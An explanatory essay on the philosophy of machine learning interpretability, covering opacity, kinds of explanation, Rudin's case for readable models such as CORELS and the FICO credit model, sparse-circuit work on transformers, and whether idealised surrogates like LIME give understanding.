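# What to expect of explanations and understanding of machine learning models

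## What it means to explain and to understand a learned model

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to make learned models and their behavior understandable to people. It focuses on deep neural networks. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, mention models that diagnose skin cancer, search for exoplanets and beat human champions at Go, and add that even computer scientists often do not understand why deep networks succeed or what exactly they learn. Someone whose loan or parole depends on a network has a stronger claim to know its reasons than a Go player baffled by a move. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" by an algorithm, though lawyers disagree about what it guarantees.

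Researchers also use the word "explainability". Beisbart and Räz found no agreed difference between it and "interpretability", and treated the two as synonyms. The last open task listed in their survey of the philosophical literature is to work out what people can reasonably expect of interpretability. This requires knowing what an explanation of a learned model is, and why anyone needs one when the whole model is already available.

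### Why access is not enough

A conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote. If a bank's old software rejected everyone whose debts exceeded half their income, a programmer wrote the line of code that did so. The developers of a learned model specify only how it learns. They choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the data, and training then sets the values of the model's parameters (Zednik, 2019, *Solving the Black Box Problem*). The developers therefore do not fully determine how the model solves the problem. This is much of the appeal of machine learning, since training can find solutions that no human would have thought of.

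*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how a neural network is built and trained. The network is a mathematical function made of many units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers in the training data. Starting from some initial weights, an algorithm, usually a version of gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss. Nobody writes rules about tumours or borrowers at any stage. The developers then test the network on examples they held back, and if it does badly, they change the settings and train it again.

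Students in a first machine learning course often have to write the training algorithm themselves, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out, and a developer can print every weight in the trained network. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is correct that networks are "structurally transparent" but that their inner workings "elude understanding".

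Explanations of how learned models can be opaque usually start from a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if, given the person's nature, they could not know them all. A simulation runs through so many steps, so fast, that no human or group of humans can follow it. Beisbart and Räz say the same of neural networks, both while they train and while they turn one input into one output. Zednik adds that following every step is impossible only in practice, because time, money and computing power are limited, so better tools can reduce the opacity.

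The amount of detail in a network is only part of what makes it hard to understand. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says of a glass of water that a computer able to track every molecule would give you only "a mountain of computer tape", in which you would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature. A network's weights present the same problem. Zednik notes that many networks come to represent abstract properties of their data that do not correspond to individual weights, so a person could know every weight and still not know what explains the network's behaviour. Humphreys later called this difficulty representational opacity, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses. The opacity lies in the representation itself as well as in the number of steps.

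Humphreys's 2009 definition does not specify what counts as an epistemically relevant element. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that a computation divided into a few large pieces is not opaque, because a scientist can know them all, and that it is not opaque when divided into single additions either, because it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it hard to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This definition fits learned models better because it allows for degrees, so a small decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) can be much less opaque than a large network, and because it includes understanding, whereas Humphreys's included only knowledge.

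### What gets explained, and by what

Someone who asks "Why did the model do that?" may want any of several different things, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion. Zednik borrows an example from earlier work, in which a bank's loan model takes an applicant's income, date of birth and home address and outputs a number for the financial risk of lending to them. For one applicant, it outputs 0.794, which is fairly high. Suppose the bank turns her down.

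Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, classifies explanations by which part of machine learning is being explained (the *explanandum*) and which part does the explaining (the *explanans*). He distinguishes five parts: the system in the world, here people who borrow money and do or do not repay it; the dataset, a sample of past loans; the function, meaning the complete pairing of inputs with outputs; the model that computes the function, with its layers and weights; and the optimisation procedure that trained the model. It is useful to distinguish the function from the model because two models with quite different internal structures could compute the same function.

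| What somebody wants explained | A question about the loan model | What might do the explaining |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Why did this applicant score 0.794? | Her data, together with the trained model |
| The whole input-output function | How does the score depend on income, age and address across all applicants? | The function's answers to new test cases, or the model and its training |
| The inner working | What do the middle layers compute, and how do they combine it? | The model's parts and the relations between them |
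| The success of training | Why does the model do well on applicants it never met in training? | The training procedure, the data and the type of model |

Most of the well-known methods use the trained model to explain single outputs. An outsider who can only submit applications and read scores is in a poorer position, and can at best explain the function using the function itself. Räz uses the scheme to clarify the common claim that people subject to a model's decisions have no interest in its inner workings. The refused applicant may not want the layers explained to her, but she may still need an explanation of her score that *draws on* the layers, because it could reveal things she couldn't learn by submitting any number of applications.

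Theorists study why training succeeds. Many deep networks have so many adjustable weights relative to training examples that one would expect them to memorise the examples and fail on new ones. Mostly they do well on new ones, and Räz reports several promising proposals about why but no satisfactory answer. Mathematicians have proved that certain kinds of network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. But this shows only that a good network exists, and ordinary training might never find it. Stein and Raidl call the general problem of understanding training *learning opacity*. They distinguish it from *prediction opacity*, which is not knowing what real-world patterns the learned function encodes. They suspect that some learning opacity is permanent because it comes from features that training needs, such as its sensitivity to the starting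 weights.

### Explaining something and understanding it

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that sending the applicant all the bank's weights would be a good explanation in at least one respectable sense. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. One can explain why it put a given image in a given category by listing the numbers that encode the image, every weight and connection, and the rule that the most probable category wins. The result follows by deduction. This satisfies the account of explanation that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim put forward in 1948, in which explaining a thing means deducing it from a law together with particular facts. Erasmus and colleagues write that "you can explain things you cannot understand", and the list is still an explanation even though its millions of entries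 stop people from understanding it.

Beisbart and Räz object that this view relies too much on stipulation. Computer scientists work hard at explainability, so presumably they do not think they already have it. Räz adds that Hempel's account offers weak support, as philosophers have long known that it admits bad explanations. He also holds that a full record of everything that produced an output does not explain it, because nobody can take it all in. He seems right for the purpose of setting expectations, since no applicant would accept such a printout as an answer. But Erasmus and colleagues are right that, however we define "explanation", an account can be entirely true and still not help the person who receives it.

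There is also more than one kind of understanding. *Understanding why* something happened requires explanatory information about it. *Objectual understanding* is understanding of a whole subject, such as a language or the loan model. According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), objectual understanding typically requires knowing the subject and grasping how its parts fit together, and a person can have some of it without an explanation. For example, a loan officer who has watched the model for ten years may know that it disadvantages young applicants and that small changes in income barely affect its scores. She may be able to guess most scores before they appear, yet be unable to explain why this applicant got 0.794. The applicant, on the other hand, might learn why they got that score but nothing else about the model.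 Beisbart and Räz lean towards objectual understanding as the aim of interpretability because it includes answers to many sorts of question.

Beisbart and Räz, drawing on earlier work in philosophy of science, warn that hindsight and overconfidence strongly influence the *feeling* of understanding, so a reader's satisfaction is poor evidence that an explanation is good. They mention that one could instead look at what a person can do, for instance whether they can say what would have happened if the facts had been different.

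### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

The two broad approaches to understanding a learned model are to build one that people can read and to train whichever model works best and explain it later.

Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, splits readability into three demands: a person should be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, each part of the model should have an intuitive meaning, and it should be possible to prove things about how the training algorithm behaves. The American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, and it cites interpretability as a reason. Lipton doubts that linear models and rule lists are readable just because of their type. A long enough rule list, or a formula with enough terms, can be harder to follow than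 a compact neural network. Even a single weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has information about old age.

A *post-hoc explanation* explains a model that is already trained and was not built to be readable. One common technique uses a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, either everywhere or only near one input. To explain the refusal, an analyst could make many slightly altered copies of the application, collect the network's score for each, and fit a short formula to the results. The formula then approximates the network's scores for applications similar to the original.

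Another family of methods, called *feature attribution*, scores how much each input variable contributed to an output. For images, the scores are often drawn as a heatmap over the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Zednik describes, works backwards from the output, using the weights and each neuron's activity to divide responsibility layer by layer until every pixel has a share. Zednik illustrates the benefit with an old and probably apocryphal story about a network that seemed to learn to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones, but all the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud. A heatmap would probably have highlighted the clouds. The method is limited because a person must recognise what the highlighted pixels depict, and networks are good at picking up patterns that don't resemble anything familiar.

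### One refusal, seven properties

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that the model rejected her because her income is too low. People who argue about interpretability are often judging such an explanation by different properties.

*Factivity* is the requirement that an explanation, or the content of someone's understanding, be true. If the network marked her down for her address, and would have refused her even on twice the salary, the bank's letter fails the requirement, however sensible it sounds. Philosophers disagree about how widely the requirement applies. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) contrasts factivists, who think genuine understanding requires wholly true explanations, with non-factivists, who think an approximate model can be enough.

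*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what a model does or how it does it. An explanation can be faithful to what the model does without being faithful to how. For example, if rich people happen to live on certain streets, a surrogate that uses only income might agree with the network about nearly every one of a group of similar applicants, even though the network uses their addresses.

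*Completeness* is how much of the behaviour in question the explanation covers. The letter covers one refusal, but not why the score was 0.794 rather than 0.7, or how the model treats everybody else. The printout of all the weights leaves out nothing about the calculation, but it fails on *graspability*, which is whether a person with suitable training can take in an explanation and use it. Räz wants explanations to be graspable in principle, after study or with guidance, so that the standard doesn't depend on what one reader happens to find clear. The usual way to make an explanation easier to grasp is *idealisation*, or deliberate distortion, such as telling the applicant that her risk falls in a straight line as her income rises when the real curve has many kinks.

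An explanation is *unique* if it is the only one that meets the stated standards. Suppose a rejected loan applicant would have got the loan with a higher income, and also with the same income but a different address. There may be no single reason for the rejection, in which case two honest analysts could send her letters giving different reasons.

*Audience-dependence* means that what counts as a good explanation depends on who asks and for what purpose. Zednik illustrates this with the people involved with the loan model. The teller who enters the data needs to know that the date of birth goes in year first. The employee who makes the decision needs to know that 0.794 means high risk. A regulator wants to know whether the model has learned to treat a foreign place of birth as a sign of high risk, and the engineer who has to correct the model needs to know which of its internal variables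 carry that effect.

The last is *usefulness*, meaning what an explanation lets a person do. The applicant might want to know the smallest change to her circumstances that would flip the decision. Räz treats this as a legitimate explanatory question but notes that it takes the model for granted. She could learn how to change her circumstances without learning whether the bank should have used this model at all, which may be what she ought to contest.

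### Too complicated or false

Beisbart and Räz ask philosophers to say which of these properties people can expect of explanations and understanding of a learned model. They worry that two desirable ones, being true and being simple enough to understand, conflict. Many deep networks are so complicated that people can understand them only through simplifications, which usually involve idealisations, and idealisations are false. Beisbart and Räz cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who says that a completely correct explanation would just duplicate the original model. So an explanation of a deep network seems to be either too complicated or false, and unusable either way.

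Räz reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He argues that an explanation must be both graspable and based on facts, and that most of the difficulty of explaining well comes from the tension between these two requirements.

The dilemma assumes that people cannot understand the true account of a deep network, that a false account cannot help them, and that someone insists on using a deep network. Each of the four views in the debate can be read as a reply to one of these assumptions, or to the underlying demand for a true account of how the model works.

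Rudin accepts the dilemma for black-box models and avoids it by calling for models simple enough to need no separate explanation, at least where the stakes are high. Philosophers such as Catherine Elgin and Andrés Páez hold that a simplified model can give real understanding of a complicated one even if the simplified account is false. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work on the assumption that a network's true workings are orderly enough for people to recover and follow. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes this approach as analysing a model's computations in terms of basic mathematical processes, algorithms or circuits (parts of the computation that produce a particular behaviour). Others judge explanations by their use. On the pragmatist view that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*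 (2026) sets out, an explanation that lets people intervene reliably on a model is valuable even if nobody can prove that it matches the model's "true" computation.

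## The view that only simple models can be truly explained

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and banks should use models people can read directly instead of trying to explain black boxes. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

### Why a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere

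Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong." A completely correct explanation would duplicate the black box, and if people could also read it, nobody would need the original. So if a black box does need explaining, any simpler stand-in must disagree with it on some inputs.

The errors would matter less if people knew where they were. If a stand-in matches the decisions of the bank's network for 90% of applicants, it gets the other 10% wrong, and the refused applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

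A stand-in can also match a model's outputs while misrepresenting how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model used race even after controlling for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and race is correlated with both age and criminal history in the data. Rudin concludes that ProPublica could not infer from its linear model which input variables COMPAS uses. She would call such stand-ins "summaries of predictions" and reserve "explanation" for accounts of what a model computes.

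Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Pixel heatmaps, or saliency maps, show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers rarely notice that the map for a wrong label can look similar.

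Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM hardly did. These tests can only rule methods out, since a map that changes with the weights may still mislead.

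Rudin's first step proves less than she claims, however, because it applies only to explanations meant to replace the whole model. A statement can be true of a model without reproducing it. One of her own examples, "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified", can be exactly true of a network that nobody understands. She replies that such statements don't help a judge or loan officer combine the model's output with facts outside the database, but this objection concerns their usefulness rather than their truth. Her argument does establish that a simpler model cannot match a black box everywhere if the black box has no simple equivalent. Theorists have since studied how long an exact explanation has to be.

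### Three rules against 130 questions

Rudin also argues that people often lose nothing by using a readable model. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) tested this on data ProPublica had collected about 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. They tried to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years.

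Their algorithm, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for length. Here the penalty was half a percentage point per rule, so an extra rule had to reduce the error by at least that much. The number of possible lists is astronomical, but CORELS can discard whole families of them by proving that none could beat the best list found so far. When it finishes, it has a proof that no list built from the same candidate rules scores better on the training data. This was typical of the lists it found:

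1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

This is the whole model. It easily passes Lipton's test that a person should be able to work through the entire calculation in reasonable time.

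| | Rule lists from CORELS | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Age, sex, number of prior offences | More than 130 questionnaire items |
| Who can inspect the calculation | Anyone | The company that owns it |
| Mean accuracy over ten test sets | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Standard deviation | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |

The length of the COMPAS questionnaire makes errors likely. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one error (about 73%, if the errors are independent).

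The comparison with COMPAS is a weaker test of Rudin's view than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so it is not a learned model, and Rudin thinks that people could read it if the company published it. The result is therefore mainly evidence against keeping models secret. Her view gets better support from the finding by Angelino and colleagues that their model also matched random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and which nobody can read. But 66% accuracy is not very good. Angelino and colleagues say that current justice-system data cannot support highly accurate predictions, and complexity can add little to a model when the data contain so little signal.

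Readability did not make the predictions fair either. Like COMPAS, the rule lists wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black defendants than for white ones. CORELS never selected a rule about race when the researchers included one among the candidates, but black defendants in the data were on average younger and had more prior offences (4.4 against 2.6). A defence lawyer who can read the three rules can at least see where the disparity may come from and argue about whether age should count.

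### A credit model with nothing hidden

Lending provides a better test, because the readable model was compared with real black boxes. In 2018 FICO ran a public contest with about 10,000 applications for home equity credit. Each application had 23 input variables, and the task was to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe the model that Rudin's team entered. It is additive, meaning that each input variable contributes its own points and the points are summed. The team divided the variables into ten groups, such as length of credit history and past delinquency. Within a group, each variable earns points according to the range it falls in. An applicant whose external risk estimate is 33, for example, gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 +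 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points. A standard S-shaped function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns each group's total into a probability of default, r₁ to r₁₀. The final risk combines these:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

The weights α cannot be negative, so a worse result in one group can never lower the overall risk. The team imposed similar limits on many individual variables. Without these limits, the model might treat a longer credit history as a sign of higher risk, which could break lending rules.

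The additive model got 73.8% of held-out cases right. XGBoost, a popular method that builds many decision trees in sequence, got 73.2%, and the best neural network got 73.1%. These gaps are much smaller than the variation of about two points between test sets, so the result is best read as a tie. The black boxes did that well only after Chen and colleagues gave them the same carefully chosen ranges that the additive model used. XGBoost got 70.9% on the raw variables. Much of the skill lay in preparing the data, as Rudin would expect. She recalls that in her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the large improvements came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and fixing them.

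The additive model won the contest's FICO Recognition Award, and a team from IBM won first prize. According to FICO, the judges gave the IBM team's explanations the highest score for usefulness to a data scientist who had not seen the model's prediction, and for how quickly that person could get through them. The IBM researchers were also working on readable models. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) presents a method for learning short combinations of "and" and "or" conditions, which reached 71.1% when Rudin's team ran it on the credit data. Rudin concluded that nobody in the contest had needed a complex algorithm. FICO nevertheless took the contest as evidence that complex algorithms can be explainable.

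The contest also produced good evidence against her claim that a simpler explanation must be wrong. Her team's system can tell a refused applicant something like "all 594 past applicants whose accounts averaged under 48 months old were also predicted to default". This statement is far simpler than the model and is true of every past case it covers. Her team calls it a summary because it does not describe the model's calculation, but the applicant still learns something about how the model treats similar applicants.

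These results are from 2021 or earlier. They are strong evidence that readable models matched the black boxes of that time on two noisy problems, but they don't establish how readable models compare with the best methods for tabular data in 2025 and 2026.

### When to expect a readable model

Rudin argues that these ties should be common. All the models that predict nearly as well as the best one form the *Rashomon set*, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. When data are limited and noisy, many different models will do about equally well, so the set is large. A large and varied set probably includes some simple models. If so, an accurate and readable model exists, though finding it may take a lot of computation.

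She presents this as a conjecture, qualified by "probably", but it does make sense of the evidence. Reoffending and loan default are noisy, and variables such as age and number of prior offences already mean something to people. A single pixel in a photograph means nothing by itself, so a rule list over pixels would be unreadable at any length. Räz similarly draws the usual practical distinction that deep networks may suit unstructured data such as images, while other models may suit tables whose columns have an intuitive meaning.

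For images, Rudin builds the reasoning people use into the network. Her group's prototype networks compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and add up the similarities to choose a species. She reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were built from, but on a standard collection of bird photographs, one got about 80% right when the best networks of the time got about 89%. The prototype networks are also only partly readable. A person can see that the network matched one head to another, but nobody can read the ordinary deep layers that compute the similarity.

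### Language models built to be read

Readable models are harder still to design for language. The most serious attempt comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. In an ordinary "dense" network, nearly every weight is in use and a concept may be spread over many neurons. This kind of spreading is much harder when each neuron has only a few connections.

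The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. For each one, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while the rest of the network was fixed at its average activity. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

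Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Longer text dilutes this average, so the researchers predicted that the model would close a very long nested list with too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

This is a much fuller explanation than a heatmap, but it requires a lot of computation and manual work. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. They do not expect sparse models will ever match the most capable systems, and they had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Working out three circuits by hand took roughly a day each, even though they had picked ones that looked simple. As a partial remedy, they trained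 sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned translations between the two. Changing the "quote type" signal in the sparse model then changed the dense model's choice of quotation mark too, but a second test of this kind worked less well.

Another difficulty with counting this as a success for Rudin's side is that people read a small circuit that an algorithm has cut out of the weight-sparse transformer, rather than the transformer itself. The circuit is a separate, simpler model and may misrepresent the original. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that this happens. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits were smaller. But the cutting procedure could also find a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were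 enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

In another test, Drori ran the cutting procedure 100 times on sentences with two names of opposite gender, where the model had to pick the pronoun that matched the first name. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have been doing something different from those circuits. Drori switched unused nodes off, whereas OpenAI had held them at their average, and this may have made the failures worse. Drori blames the cutting procedure and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

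Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights rather than circuits. They delete a weight, see which predictions change, and have a language model write a short description of when the weight matters. They then test the description on new text. To pass, restoring the weight only where the description applies must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else must undo at most 25%. On their strictest count, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed, and 9.6% in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that holds up, and a description of when a weight matters does not explain what it does.

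### What counts as simple

Rudin's advice depends on being able to tell which models are simple, and simplicity has no single formal definition. CORELS counts rules. Methods for point-scoring systems count the terms with nonzero points, and OpenAI counted the connections in a circuit. Such measures can rank the same models differently. When Gao and colleagues made their models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models became more capable and their circuits got smaller. Judging simplicity by total size would have put these models in the wrong order. Rudin's team likewise considers its two-layer credit model easier to understand than a single-layer version, because the extra layer divides the calculation into meaningful parts.

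Räz argues against looking for one uniform notion of interpretability, though he hopes there need not be endlessly many. Rudin agrees that no all-purpose definition is possible and wants each field to set its own. That is reasonable for a hospital building its own model, but it works less well for her proposed law, which would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A model made of three rules is readable by any measure. A regulator would have more trouble deciding whether an additive model with 23 variables and dozens of ranges counts as readable, since a patient person could work through it with a calculator but many applicants could not. Her weaker proposal, that companies selling black boxes must report how accurate readable models are on the same task, would at least make the alternatives public. Experiments are needed to find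 out whether people make better decisions with shorter models.

### Accuracy is also a kind of truth

A less accurate risk model gives a bank more false predictions about borrowers. If the bank accepts a drop of two percentage points in accuracy to get a readable model, it will be wrong about two more applicants in every hundred, although it will be able to explain each mistake fully. Anyone who wants readable models because they care about truth should count those extra errors as a loss of truth. Readable models lost no accuracy on the Florida and credit data, but they lost some on bird photographs, and with language they lose so much that they are hardly an option.

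Rudin responds with the good point that accuracy on test data can be a poor guide to truth about the world. She cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images. The word described the X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. Such a network can score well until the hospital buys new equipment. She thinks a readable model would have exposed the problem immediately.

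A readable model can also mislead people about the world, because a clear rule is easy to mistake for a cause. Angelino and colleagues warn that their rule lists only predict and should not be used to make policy. Their data track new charges, so the third rule on their list would fit just as well if the police watched people with long criminal records more closely, even though it looks like a finding that a long record leads people to reoffend.

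## The view that partly false explanations can give understanding

People will go on using deep networks where nobody can build a readable model that works well enough, as with photographs and language. Rudin objects that a simpler account of such a black box must be wrong somewhere. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, agree, but think that it can still give people real understanding. Both draw on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that scientists could not understand the world as they do without models that are literally false.

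### The gas that does not exist

The usual example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which connects the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas through a constant R. It describes a gas whose molecules take up almost no room and never attract one another. As Elgin points out, there are no such molecules. The van der Waals equation, (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, is more accurate, because the constant a corrects for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they fill. Physicists still use the simpler law because it is easy to calculate with, it is nearly right over a wide range of conditions, and they know where that range ends. A pupil who learns it can work out why a sealed can may burst in a fire, which seems to show understanding.

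Elgin calls such models "true enough". In the passage Páez quotes, she says a model can be true enough because it is approximately true, wrong only in irrelevant respects, or wrong only in cases nobody cares about. The same model can be true enough for one purpose and not for another.

Some useful models are much further from the truth. Fleisher takes an example from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. Vampire bats must feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not. To explain how this sharing could evolve, biologists model it as a repeated game in which two players who help each other do better in the long run. The model assumes that the bats always meet in pairs, reproduce asexually and live in an infinitely large population. These assumptions are plainly false, but together they remove the accidents of genetics and food supply that would otherwise hide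 the advantage of sharing.

### Why Páez gives up factivity

Páez has three reasons for making understanding, rather than explanation, the goal of interpretability. Two concern the people who use a model. Doctors and parole officers will not become computer scientists, so an account of the model has to suit what they already know. And whether they trust the model depends on their interests and tolerance for risk as well as on what they are told about it.

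The remaining reason is that most philosophical theories require an explanation to be true, in that it must state the actual causes of a thing or the laws it falls under. Páez thinks deep networks make this impossible, because a person could examine the training data and every weight and still be unable to trace a particular success or failure to a causal path through the hidden layers. Understanding is less demanding, because what provides it can be partly false. A map of an underground railway helps travellers because it gets the distances between stations wrong, as long as it shows the right lines and stations.

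This argument has a gap. The printout of weights that Erasmus and colleagues describe is a true causal account of an output, but people can't follow it. Researchers who look for circuits hope to find a true account that people can follow. If they fail, it doesn't follow that a false account would give understanding, since understanding may be impossible. Páez therefore needs examples in which a false account of why something happened plainly gave understanding.

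The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines someone who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. This person does not understand why his house burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, yet it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

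But the homeowner is wrong about the cause, while the engineer may be right to conclude that a girder was carrying more than it could bear. The error in Newton's theory is far too small to affect that conclusion. Some philosophers, whom Páez calls moderate factivists, require only that the central claims be true, so the bridge case is not a counterexample to their view.

The same distinction applies to the bank's letter, which said that the applicant's income was too low. If the network's output does depend on income, but the bank describes a kinked curve as a straight line, the letter is like the engineer's report. If the output depended on her address instead, the applicant is in the homeowner's position.

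### Fleisher's signs of an idealisation

In a 2021 article in *Science*, Babic and colleagues called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" that yields only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher restates their complaint as the argument that a surrogate probably provides no significant understanding of a network, because it computes a different function and sometimes gives different answers. He accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because the ideal gas law has the same two faults and still helps us understand gases.

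His test case is LIME, a popular method from 2016 that fits a linear surrogate near one input. LIME makes altered copies of the input, which for a photograph means covering parts of the image in grey, and gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In one well-known demonstration, LIME showed that a network that was good at telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background. The network does not calculate with a linear formula, but its developers still learned an important truth about it, that it would fail on pictures without the snow.

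Fleisher lists three benefits of idealisations in science and treats them as signs that a falsehood is an idealisation and not just a mistake. First, the falsehood makes the model simple enough to follow. Second, it shows what doesn't matter, which Fleisher calls "flagging", a term he takes from Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa. For example, when physicists set the attraction between molecules to zero, their colleagues can tell that the attraction makes no important difference. Third, it leaves out real influences so that one pattern stands out, as the infinite population of bats does.

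LIME seems to bring all of these benefits. A person could work out its formula with pen and paper. It greys out the parts of a photograph that hardly affected the label. It also covers only small changes, so it leaves out large ones that might alter a decision but that few applicants could make.

These signs are weak evidence by themselves. Fleisher concedes that anyone can write down a simple falsehood, and he counts the signs in a model's favour only if it also predicts well and has the other virtues of a good scientific model. LIME also differs from the ideal gas law. A physicist can recover that law by setting a and b to zero in the van der Waals equation, so she knows exactly what it leaves out. Someone using LIME does not have a more accurate formula to simplify. Fleisher replies to this objection that other respectable idealisations lack such a formula too. That may justify calling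 LIME an idealisation, but physicists also use their knowledge of what a model leaves out to tell when it is safe to use.

### When a surrogate's errors are harmless

A very small example makes it possible to see the omitted part. Suppose that a model computes f(x, y) = xy and that someone wants to understand how it behaves near x = 2 and y = 3. The product can be rewritten exactly as

xy = 6 + 3(x − 2) + 2(y − 3) + (x − 2)(y − 3)

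Dropping the last term leaves a linear surrogate, 3x + 2y − 6. LIME would find about the same formula if it sampled points evenly around (2, 3).

In the surrogate, adding 1 to x always raises the output by 3, and adding 1 to y always raises it by 2. The last two columns show the true effects.

| Point | Surrogate | True value | True effect of adding 1 to x | True effect of adding 1 to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
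| (2, 3) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| (2.1, 3.1) | 6.5 | 6.51 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| (4, 3) | 12 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| (4, 5) | 16 | 20 | 5 | 4 |

The surrogate is very accurate at (2.1, 3.1) and poor at (4, 5), where it falls short by 4. The error is always the missing term, (x − 2)(y − 3), which is zero if only one variable changes from (2, 3) and grows quickly if both do. A user who can tolerate an error of 0.1 can safely move both variables by up to about 0.3, but can't know this from the formula 3x + 2y − 6 alone.

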